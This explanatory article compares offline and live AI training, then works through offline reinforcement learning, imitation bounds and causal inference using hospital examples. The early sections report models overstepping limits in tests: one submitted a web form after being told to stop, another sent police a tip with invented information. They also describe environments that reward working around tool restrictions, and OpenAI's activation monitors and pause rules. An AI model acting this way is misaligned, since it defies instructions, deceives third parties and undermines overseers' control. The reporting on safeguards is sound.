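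Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while the company ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

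The strictest rules applied to Astra, a model then in development that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities. Many of its training and testing workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which limited the delay to research that might make such a pause unnecessary.

Watching the learner takes extra computing power throughout training. In OpenAI's system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the alert involves a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real violation within another 30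 minutes, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the model activity being watched, although the figure varies considerably between workloads.

Testing the isolation costs computing power too. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI's tests of its new restrictions used hundreds of billions of tokens.

Not all of this is due to the offline environment. The August pauses were part of a wider security programme that also covered monitoring and alignment, and a developer training models with live access would need monitoring at least as much. None of the figures separately measures the resources spent on copying the web, or the loss from whatever a model fails to learn from the copy. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its requirements as a whole slow model releases.

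A stricter form of separation is air-gapping, which means physically disconnecting data centres from the internet. According to UNN, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that research teams would then practically have to move into the data centres, wherever in the world those are, because they could no longer work on the machines remotely. He called this a huge overhead and said it wasn't clear to him that the security benefits were large enough to justify it for a company acting alone.

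His objection doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's policy, since a model can practise on cached pages while researchers still reach the computers from their offices. But the point about acting alone still applies. If only one company isolates its models during training, it protects everyone's websites but bears the whole delay while its competitors keep training. That trade-off would change if the other leading developers adopted the same rule.

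UNN also paraphrases an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who gives a more practical reason why isolation is difficult. Training runs need many kinds of tools and resources, and thousands of researchers are constantly creating, changing and testing environments. An adequate barrier may become inadequate within days because someone has added a new service behind it. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer nevertheless considers the problem tractable.

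### Anthropic's restriction covers tests

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has restricted live internet access in a different part of the process, the internal evaluations it uses to test its models. The restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, which describes a report Anthropic published on 9 October 2026. The company has moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. The Tribune doesn't mention an equivalent restriction on training, although Anthropic is also reviewing records from its training environments.

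The restriction followed a review that found models taking unwanted actions on real websites during tests. In one run, a model submitted an online form after being told to stop before that step. In another, a model sent a police force a tip containing invented information. The recipients' system flagged the tip as spam and did not forward it. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal effects.

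These cases show that a frozen system can affect the outside world during a test, just as a learner can during training. They also show that an offline copy needs to let the model attempt dangerous actions without real effects. If the "submit" button on a copy of the police website only recorded what was submitted, the false report would appear in the log and reach nobody. A simple saved page would also be safe, but its button wouldn't work, so the model couldn't submit anything and the testers might conclude that it was well behaved.

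A badly built environment can also teach a model to misbehave. The Tribune reports that Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for working around the restrictions on their tools. Such an environment could arise by accident. If a task's answer is on a page that the permitted search tool can't open, the model can earn a reward only by getting around the tool. The fault lies in the reward and the choice of task, and would exist whether or not the page was live.

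Anthropic also tested its automatic detection and blocking tools on the cases it had discovered, and the tools blocked all of them. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, because new kinds of misbehaviour may not resemble the known ones.

### The gap between the copy and the world

A policy that does well in a closed environment may do worse outside it, because the environment represents the real world inaccurately in some places. One can calculate the largest possible drop in performance.

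Imagine that the hospital runs the same policy on a simulated patient and on a real one, both starting in the same condition. Let ε be the largest difference, in any situation, between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any set of next states. Then the two cases can be matched up so that they separate with a probability of at most ε in any given hour. After T hours they are still identical with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. Cases that stay identical earn the same reward. The others can differ by at most 2, since the reward is −1 for a death and 1 for a recovery. So for stays of up to T hours,

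|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ 2 · [1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ]

With an hourly error of 1% and a stay of three days, the right-hand side is about 1.03, about half the width of the range from −1 to 1. With an error of 0.1%, it falls to about 0.14. Small errors matter because treatment takes many steps, and each starts from the result of the one before.

The same reasoning applies to web tasks. If each click has a 1% chance of producing a page different from the live one, and each task is scored as a success or a failure, the success rate can be off by about 10 percentage points after ten clicks and about 63 after a hundred. Closed environments should therefore be most reliable for short tasks, but developers increasingly want agents that can work for hours.

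The real difference is usually smaller than the limit, since many errors don't affect the outcome and others cancel out. But ε is hard to measure. A simulator may be very accurate for the treatments doctors normally give but inaccurate for those a new policy selects. Checking it against old cases would then underestimate its error on the new policy's treatments.

The best evidence of how much ability a model loses by training offline would come from an experiment. A developer would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks with the same number of attempts, one in the closed environment and the other on live websites, then give both the same test on live sites. Suppose the copy trained offline solves 75% of tasks in its own environment and 60% on live sites, while the copy trained live solves 65% on live sites. The loss from training offline would be 5 points, the difference between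 the two copies' scores on live sites. The offline copy's 15-point drop when it leaves the closed environment would overstate that loss threefold.

Yang and colleagues trained an agent on live websites, and it outperformed earlier systems, but that comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from live training. The result still appears to conflict with OpenAI's position, reported by Engadget, that live access isn't necessary for training or for most evaluation. The two groups' different resources could explain much of this conflict. The alternative Yang and colleagues considered was a fixed collection of demonstrations, each showing one person's route through a site, whereas OpenAI's models can choose their own route through a very large stored collection. A small team without such a collection may have good reason to train live, even if a company that can afford to build one doesn't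 need to.

OpenAI's claim is unproven, and UNN notes that nobody yet knows how training on the cached web compares with training on the open internet. OpenAI also has difficulty finding out, because the comparison requires live training, which its policy rules out. It could compare the two methods on smaller models that pose less of a threat, but the result might understate how much a frontier model loses by training offline, because weaker models attempt shorter tasks, on which the errors of a closed environment have less time to build up.

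## Training a policy on a fixed dataset

A hospital without a simulator it trusts can still train its software on records of past cases. Each entry (s, a, r, s′) holds the state, action, reward and next state for one hour of a patient's stay. A training procedure can use these entries to copy the doctors, or it can estimate the value of each treatment and look for a policy better than theirs. Both approaches work poorly in situations that the records hardly cover.

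### Copying the doctors

Researchers call copying imitation learning, and its simplest form behaviour cloning. For each entry, the network reads s and outputs a probability for every possible treatment. The training software then adjusts the weights to reduce the log-loss, which is the sum over all entries of

ln( 1 / π(a | s) )

where a is the treatment the doctor chose. An entry adds 0.69 to the sum if the network gave the doctor's choice a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gave 90%. Language-model pretraining is the same procedure with the next piece of text as the action.

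Cloning doesn't need the rewards, but the hospital can use them to discard the stays that ended badly and clone the rest. This also favours treatments that doctors gave to patients who were less ill to begin with.

### How small copying errors grow

Suppose the clone chooses differently from the doctors in 0.1% of hours, measured on patients whom the doctors were treating. Once the clone chooses the doses itself, its first wrong dose may put a patient into a condition that none of the doctors' patients were ever in. The 0.1% figure does not cover such patients, and in the worst case the clone keeps making mistakes for the rest of the stay.

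If a stay lasts T hours, there are T chances to make the first mistake, each with probability ε, and up to T hours of further mistakes can follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound, which comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If a mistake costs at most 1 per hour, then

extra cost of the clone ≤ εT²

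For a 72-hour stay, the bound is about 5.2. It would be about 0.07 if mistakes never led to others. Doubling the stay quadruples the bound. Levine and colleagues treat this result as a warning about training any policy on fixed data, including policies that learn from rewards.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
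2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

The clone now learns from the situations it encounters, including those its own mistakes cause. If it errs with probability ε in those situations, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When a doctor can correct a wrong dose within an hour or two, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T if a wrong dose does lasting damage, and the advantage then disappears. In tests on a kart-racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

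Step 2 is live training if the clone treats real patients. With a simulator, the doctors could correct the clone's treatment of simulated patients instead.

For years, the T² looked like the price of never asking the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from the way earlier analyses measured error. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the network is capable of representing the expert's rule. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, log-loss cloning on n demonstrations gives

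J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and R is the range of the total reward for one stay. The length of the stay, T, doesn't appear directly in the bound. If every hour can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, as with DAgger. If only the final outcome counts, R doesn't depend on T. The bound assumes that the network uses the same weights at every hour, as modern networks do, since otherwise |Π| would grow with T.

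The proof compares whole stays instead of single hours. The clone and the expert go through the same situations until the clone first departs from the expert's choice. The chance that they ever disagree during a stay is therefore the same whichever of them is in charge, so one can measure it on the expert's records. A disagreement can make the outcome worse by at most R.

Foster and colleagues tested whether the clone's shortfall grows with the length of the run. It didn't grow significantly for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but it did in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complicated expert.

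Real doctors don't fit these assumptions very well. Two doctors may treat the same patient differently, and the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with T² again when rewards arrive every hour. Asking the expert along the way doesn't generally help in that case. The network may also be unable to represent the doctors' rule. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies this second problem and finds that the data contain enough information to stop errors from growing, but efficient algorithms can only partly reduce the growth.

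Doses raise a further difficulty because they can take any value in a range. A clone that prescribes 2.01 units where the doctor gave 2 already disagrees with the doctor, so disagreement is almost certain and comparing whole stays is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with T, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The result covers any method that learns only from expert data, including offline reinforcement learning, if the resulting policy responds smoothly and predictably to the state. The proof uses two possible worlds that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations alone, and shows that a policy that imitates the expert closely will destabilise at least one of them.

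In a system that Simchowitz and colleagues designed to be difficult, simple cloning drifted far off course. A diffusion policy, which produces each action by gradually removing random noise, did better, and better still when it carried out four or eight actions before looking at the new state. Doing nothing led to larger errors at first but eventually to smaller ones than any learned policy. This system is a worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment also has continuous actions, but its errors did not grow in this way.

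The choice of data can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends collecting exploratory data to make cloning work. A clone may therefore learn more from records in which doses vary and doctors recover from small mistakes than from records of perfect, uniform treatment.

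### Estimating what a treatment is worth

*Expert or not?* (2025) explains that offline reinforcement learning can combine useful stretches of behaviour from several mediocre cases. For example, one doctor might handle the first day of an infection well and another the second, though no patient in the dataset had both. A policy trained only to imitate the doctors can't easily learn to combine the two.

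To do this, the training procedure estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that follows if a patient in condition s receives treatment a and the best available treatments after that. For each entry in the file it applies the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over all treatments a′ that the policy could choose in the next hour. The expression in square brackets, called the target, is the reward received plus the estimated value of continuing as well as possible. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

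Suppose the estimate is 0.50, the entry shows a reward of 0, and the best treatment in the next hour has an estimated value of 0.80. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0.792, and with α at 0.1, the new estimate is about 0.53. The software goes through the file many times, and the outcome at discharge gradually affects the estimates for earlier hours, back to admission. The finished policy chooses the treatment with the highest Q in each situation. This procedure is called Q-learning. In a neural network, the update is a small change to the weights.

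### Why the maximum picks out mistakes

The update takes the maximum of the network's value estimates for all treatments in the next hour, including treatments that no doctor gave to such a patient. The network estimates those values by extrapolating from other cases. Some of these estimates will be too high and some too low, and taking the maximum tends to select the ones that are too high.

Suppose ten drugs are all truly worth 0.5, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten will be about 0.65. The Bellman update uses that figure as the target for the hour before, and taking the maximum there adds another overestimate. After four such steps the best estimate is about 1.09, although no patient's total reward can exceed 1.

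Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the underlying mistake extrapolation error. They showed how damaging it can be by training a standard algorithm on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two learners used this algorithm and trained on the same growing set of records, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, a learner with a million steps of expert data soon moved away from the expert's actions, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

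When the learner that controlled the robot overestimated an action, it tried the action, received a disappointing reward and lowered the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful in live training because they encourage exploration. A learner trained on fixed data can't try the actions it overestimates, so the errors remain uncorrected. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) adds that these errors can compound, since raising the value of one action in a neural network tends to raise the values of similar ones, and that the problem is worse when data are scarce. In the hospital's case, overestimating a drug does no harm during training, but the first real evidence against the drug would come from a patient.

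The mistakes also tend to favour extreme actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for simulated control tasks. The recorded actions averaged about 60–80% of the maximum size, but the actions with the highest estimated values were almost always at the maximum. A treatment policy with this fault would keep prescribing the maximum dose.

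### Keeping the policy near the records

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common ways to control these errors. A developer can restrict the policy to actions that the data support, or lower the value estimates of unsupported actions.

A restricted policy seeks high values but pays for departing from the doctors' recorded behaviour. In general form, training maximises

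E[ Q(s, a) ] − λ · D(π, π_doctors)

where D measures how different the two policies are in the same situation. With λ at zero, this is ordinary value maximisation, and with a very large λ it is close to cloning. Fujimoto and colleagues' own method, BCQ, enforces the restriction differently. One network learns to propose treatments that the doctors might have given, another may adjust the proposals slightly, and the policy picks the proposal with the highest estimated value.

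They prove that, in environments with a finite number of situations and no randomness, a simple version of this method does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, starting from any situation in the file. Patients are much less predictable, so the hospital can't rely on the guarantee. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2020), in *Offline Learning for Planning*, report that BCQ and a related method can do worse than unrestricted Q-learning when the data come from a random policy. Random data cover most actions, so extrapolation is less of a problem, and staying close to random behaviour is a bad idea.

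Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the value estimates themselves by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty lowers the estimates of actions outside the data relative to those of recorded actions, so the policy will choose an unfamiliar drug only if similar cases strongly support it. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes the drawback that the penalty can bias value estimates downwards.

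Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking about unrecorded actions in the first place. It replaces the maximum in the Bellman update with an upper expectile of the values of recorded actions. An expectile is like an average, except that it counts errors on one side more heavily. Suppose doctors gave similar patients two treatments equally often, one worth 0.2 and the other 0.8. The average is 0.5. If values above the estimate count nine times as much as values below it, the balance point m satisfies

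0.9 · (0.8 − m) = 0.1 · (m − 0.2)

which gives m = 0.74. That is close to the value of the better treatment, and the calculation never used an estimate for a drug that the doctors didn't give.

### What caution costs

These methods are forms of pessimism, which means using a low estimate of an action's value when there is little data on it. A choice between two treatments illustrates the benefits and drawbacks.

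Treatment A has 1,000 records and a success rate of 60%. Treatment B has four records, three of them successes, so its rate is 75%. A learner that compares only success rates picks B. But even if B worked only half the time, a sample of four would include at least three successes about 31% of the time.

A pessimistic learner calculates a lower limit for each treatment. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, provides one that holds in at least 95% of samples of size n:

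lower limit = observed rate − √( ln(20) / (2n) )

| Treatment | Records | Observed success | Subtracted for uncertainty | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| B | 4 | 75% | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The pessimistic learner therefore picks A. This assumes that the two treatments went to similar patients, which hospital records rarely guarantee.

If B is better, the learner will never detect this, because the frozen policy gives everybody A. Next year's file will hold thousands more records of A and the same four of B. At a success rate of 75%, B would need about 43 records before its lower limit passed A's, and somebody else would have to decide to collect them. A plain learner treating real patients would give them B immediately, and if B were worse, it would learn this only by giving those patients the worse treatment.

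Comparing more treatments requires a stricter calculation. With 100 treatments, an average of up to five lower limits could be too high, and a policy that picks the treatment with the highest limit would tend to choose one of those. To be 95% sure that all the limits hold, the hospital can replace ln(20) with ln(2000). A's limit then falls to 0.54, and B's drops below zero, so it rules nothing out.

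### Errors in a learned model

Training a policy on a learned model of patients will favour treatments whose benefits the model overestimates. If the model wrongly predicts that a very high dose cures kidney failure, the policy will learn to give that dose, because it earns more reward in the model than any treatment that really works. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *Model-Based Offline Planning*, explain that live interaction normally provides evidence against such predictions.

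A method called MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong. The theory behind it, as Angelotti and colleagues set it out, uses the reward

r(s, a) − [ γ / (1 − γ) ] · V_max · D(s, a)

V_max is the highest value that any next state can have, and D is the gap between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, the same kind of error as ε for the hospital's simulator. A policy that does well on this reduced reward does at least as well in reality. But with γ at 0.99 and V_max at 1, the penalty for a model error of just 1% takes away 0.99, almost the whole reward for a recovery.

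Nobody knows the true probabilities either, so a working version needs a substitute for D. A common choice is to train several models on the same file and penalise actions on which they disagree. This catches many guesses about unfamiliar treatments, but the models can agree and all be wrong, particularly if the same information is missing from every record. MOReL, a related method, builds a pessimistic model that discourages the policy from entering situations unlike those in the data.

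Argenson and Dulac-Arnold use the learned model for planning instead. At every step, their software simulates many possible courses of action, starting from those a clone would suggest. It averages them, giving more weight to those with higher predicted reward, and carries out the first step of the result. It found near-optimal policies for some simulated systems from as little as 50 seconds of recorded operation. An operator can also add a constraint after training. For example, a hospital could forbid a combination of drugs without retraining the policy, although the plan would still depend on the model's predictions.

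### How well the methods work now

Methods that imitate gave the strongest results in the largest recent comparison. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of graphics processor time. The best overall method on tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot arm, was ACT, which imitates short sequences of actions. On Atari games, the best method was cloning on the higher-quality part of the data. Many earlier comparisons had ranked cloning near the bottom, partly because researchers had tuned it less carefully.

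No method did best across all tasks and data sources. CQL came last overall on continuous tasks but third on Atari. Omi and colleagues suspected a fault in their version of CQL, so they ran the original code on most of the same tasks, and it performed about as well as theirs. IQL did best on data from other reinforcement learners but was much less competitive on human demonstrations, where imitation methods took the first two places. Rankings on one source of data were even worse at predicting rankings on another than rankings on randomly chosen groups of datasets were. A hospital therefore can't assume that the best method on robot data will suit records made by doctors.

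Learning from rewards still has an advantage when the recorded behaviour varies in quality. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compared cloning with IQL on data from different kinds of robots. On expert data for walking forwards, cloning scored 63.3 and IQL 63.4. When the data included the expert's earlier, clumsier attempts, cloning scored 49.7 and IQL 54.6. Hospital files probably resemble the second case, since they record decisions by both new and experienced doctors.

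Published rankings also depend heavily on details of the test. Omi and colleagues found that the winner on 10 to 15 datasets, a number earlier papers have used, differs from the winner on the full collection about 20–25% of the time. The choice of settings such as the learning rate usually mattered more than the random starting weights did, and most of the improvement on continuous tasks came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried.

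That last result is less encouraging for a hospital, because Omi and colleagues could see which settings worked by running each trained policy for 100 episodes in the simulator. A hospital with only records would have to try 25 to 50 versions on real patients to do the same, or choose by estimating each version's performance from the records, which is called off-policy evaluation. Omi and colleagues mention an earlier study of 2,560 policies in which one such estimate often ranked them well. Even so, scores from simulated benchmarks probably overstate what the same methods achieve when nobody can test the policies.

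### Noticing failure before release

The hospital can detect some failures without treating anyone. The easiest sign to recognise is an impossible value. No stay can earn more than 1, so an estimate of 1.09 means that the Bellman updates have gone wrong. Estimates that keep climbing as training continues mean the same thing. This check is less useful with pessimistic methods, because they can keep every estimate within a reasonable range while the policy is still poor.

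The hospital can also list the policy's recommendations for past patients and count how many similar patients received the same treatment. If the policy often chooses a treatment that appears in only a few records, its estimated value relies on extrapolation. Frequent recommendations of the maximum dose are especially suspect. Doctors can review these cases one by one and may recognise a dangerous treatment that the reward doesn't penalise.

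A carefully tuned clone is a useful baseline. If the value-based policy's estimated performance is no higher than the clone's, there is little reason to accept the policy's additional risks. The hospital can also train the policy several times with different starting weights and settings. If the versions recommend different treatments for the same patient, the file probably doesn't contain enough evidence to choose between them, and the software could pass that patient to a doctor.

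Accuracy on records held out of training is a poor test by itself. A clone can match the doctors in 99.9% of the hours in those records and still go badly wrong over a three-day stay, because the records come from patients whom doctors kept in familiar conditions. A better test gives the clone a simulated patient who has already received a wrong dose and checks whether its recommendations return the patient to a familiar condition. Without a simulator, the hospital can look for past cases in which a doctor had to correct a mistake and compare the clone's recommendations with what the doctor did. If the records contain few such cases, the hospital has little evidence that the clone could recover from its own error.

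## Which causal questions a fixed dataset cannot answer

Counting the records behind each recommendation protects the hospital against guesses about rare treatments. It doesn't help when the records are plentiful but misleading, which can happen if doctors chose treatments for reasons that aren't in the file.

Suppose half of the hospital's patients have a severe infection and half have a mild one. Doctors can tell the difference at the bedside, but nobody enters it in the file. They give a certain drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. For 1,000 patients, the results are:

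| | Given the drug | Of these, recovered | Not given the drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All patients | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in both groups. But the software can learn only from the bottom row, where the drug seems to lower recovery by 4 points. A policy that maximises recovery according to these records will withhold the drug from everyone. Only 50% of patients will then recover, compared with 60% under the doctors it learned from and 70% if everyone got the drug.

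Severity is a confounder here, meaning a cause of both the action and the outcome. Sicker patients were more likely to get the drug and less likely to recover, so the drug looks worse than it is.

More records of the same kind make the problem worse. With 1,000 patients, the margin of error on the 4-point difference is about 6 points, so a careful analyst would still have doubts. With a million, it shrinks to about 0.2 points, and the software reports the wrong answer with near certainty. Pessimism doesn't help either, because both options have plenty of data.

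### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest, association, covers what tends to occur together. His example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second level, intervention, covers what happens when somebody changes something. The third, the counterfactual level, covers what would have happened in a past case if somebody had acted differently.

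| Level | The hospital's question | Answer | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How many of the patients who got the drug recovered? | 58% | The file |
| Intervention | How many patients would recover if everyone got the drug? | 70% | A trial, or the file plus further knowledge |
| Counterfactual | Would this patient, who died without the drug, have lived with it? | Unknown | Usually not even a trial |

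Researchers write the first quantity as P(recovery | drug) and the second as P(recovery | do(drug)). The "do" means someone sets the variable from outside instead of recording the value it happened to take.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses two dice to illustrate the difference between observing a value and setting it. An observer who learns that the dice add up to 2 knows that both show a one, so the difference between them is zero. But if somebody announces a sum of 2 regardless of what the dice show, the chance of a zero difference stays at 1 in 6. In symbols, P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) is 1, while P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) is 1/6.

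They define "do" by means of a structural causal model, which is a list of rules for how each variable gets its value. The hospital's list has three entries:

- severity ← chance
- drug ← severity and chance
- recovery ← severity, drug and chance

An intervention replaces one rule with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Under do(drug), the second rule becomes "drug ← yes", so severity no longer affects who gets the drug. Severe cases make up 80% of treated patients in the file but 50% under the intervention, the same share as in the hospital as a whole. This difference accounts for the entire gap between 58% and 70%.

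A fixed dataset can also make a harmful treatment look helpful. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical example in which 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones do, yet treating everyone would save just 25%, and treating nobody would save 40%. The doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure, a symptom found only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. Treated patients survive if they have this resistance and die if they don't.

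Counterfactual questions remain open even after a perfect trial. Suppose the hospital runs one and finds 70% recovery with the drug and 50% without. The drug might save 20% of patients and harm nobody, or it might save 50% and kill another 30% who would otherwise have recovered. The trial results would be the same in both cases, since nobody can observe one patient both with and without the drug.

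To choose a treatment for future patients, the hospital mostly needs the second level. Levine (2021), in *Understanding the World Through Action*, writes that offline reinforcement learning has to answer counterfactual questions, because it must predict what would have happened under a different action. In Pearl's terms, however, finding a policy that does well on average requires knowing only the effects of interventions, which is more than association but less than counterfactuals.

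A table by Bareinboim and colleagues lists reinforcement learning as a second-level activity. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) has a newer version of the table that instead lists bandits, problems where a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees the payoff. Both entries describe learners that act, whereas a learner trained on ordinary hospital records has to use first-level data to answer a second-level question.

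### What the hierarchy theorem rules out

A second hospital might have patients who are all equally ill and doctors who decide whom to treat by tossing a coin. The drug does slight harm there, so 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 62% of untreated patients. Its file looks just like the first hospital's, but the first hospital should give the drug to everybody and the second to nobody. No algorithm given only the files can recommend the right policy to both hospitals, because its input is the same in both cases.

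Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this situation is normal. For any system of causes, there is another that produces the same associations but responds differently to some intervention. Similarly, for almost every system, there is another that gives the same results in every possible experiment but a different answer to some counterfactual question. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. This result, the causal hierarchy theorem, applies however much data and computing power the learner has.

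The theorem guarantees that some causal question will stay open, but the records may still narrow the possible answers. In the first hospital's file, 290 of 1,000 patients got the drug and recovered. If everyone had received it, the 500 untreated patients might all have recovered or none might have, so the recovery rate would lie between 29% and 79%. The same reasoning gives 31% to 81% if nobody had received it. The drug's effect therefore lies between −52 and +48 points. That rules out a very large benefit, but for a yes-or-no outcome like this one, the range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero.

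Records can still support causal conclusions when combined with other knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, and much of their work concerns the assumptions that make such conclusions possible. According to Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, researchers get past the theorem's limit by considering only some of the conceivable causal systems. Sometimes experts can justify this restriction, and at other times researchers argue that it excludes only a negligible share of the possibilities. One such assumption is that doctors toss a coin. At the second hospital, it would make the 58% and 62% correct estimates of the drug's effect. A learner at the first hospital that made the same assumption would be wrong and could not discover the mistake from its file.

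### A trial, or a missing column

A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so severity has no influence on who gets it. With 90 patients in each group, the hospital can expect about 63 recoveries with the drug and 45 without. The difference of 20 points is nearly three times its standard error of about 7 points, and a trial of this size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. The hospital can therefore learn from 180 patients what it could not learn from a million records. But the trial also withholds the drug from 90 patients and, going by the averages, about 18 more of them would have recovered with it.

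The hospital can avoid that cost if it starts recording severity. It can then use the adjustment formula, which *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) illustrates with aspirin and headaches:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the confounder. The formula weights the recovery rate at each level of severity by how common that level is among all patients. This gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% with the drug and 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50% without it. The misleading 58% came from weighting the same recovery rates for the drug by the proportions among treated patients only, 80% severe and 20% mild.

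For the formula to work, z must include every important common cause of treatment and recovery, but doctors also respond to things that are hard to record, such as a patient's colour or a relative's description of the previous night. A roughly accurate record may not be enough. If the severity label is wrong for one patient in five, at random, the adjusted recovery rates are about 61% with the drug and 59% without, so the estimate misses nine-tenths of the benefit. The file must also contain treated and untreated patients at every level of severity. If doctors had given the drug to every severe case, the file would have no recovery rate for untreated severe cases, which the formula requires.

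The hospital should also leave some columns out of the adjustment. If the drug works by raising blood pressure, comparing only patients who had the same blood pressure after treatment will hide its benefit.

Records of a machine's decisions are often easier to use. Suppose a frozen program chose last year's treatments, and the file contains everything the program received as input. No unrecorded fact about the patients can have directly influenced its choices, so adjusting for the inputs removes the confounding. But the program must have chosen different treatments for similar patients, or there will be nothing to compare. This makes Levine's proposal more attractive than it first appears. He imagines a robot that tries to bring about different outcomes when it is otherwise idle, and an offline method that learns from the records. Those records would not have the hospital's confounding problem,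 because the robot itself chose the actions. However, collecting them would still require letting the robot act in the real world, and Levine's article reports no experiments of its own.

### How many experiments would be enough

The drug example involves one suspected effect, but a developer who wants a full causal model needs to know which of many variables affect which others. Researchers draw this as a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it affects directly. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to find all the arrows.

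Two variables, such as blood pressure and kidney function, may be correlated in the records. If experimenters randomise one of them and the other still varies with it, the first affects the second. If the connection disappears, either the second affects the first or neither affects the other. Experimenters can learn whether a connection exists by observing both without randomising either, but they learn nothing about this pair by randomising both at once.

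Every pair of variables therefore needs one experiment that randomises exactly one of the two, plus either a plain observation or an experiment that randomises only the other. With N variables, randomising one at a time can take N − 1 experiments. If experimenters can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough.

The logarithm comes from repeatedly splitting the variables in half. Suppose there are eight variables, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises those whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises one and not the other. A round of observation without randomising brings the total to four, compared with seven when randomising one variable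 at a time. For 100 variables the totals are 7 and 99. If each experiment can randomise at most ten of the 100, the total is 26.

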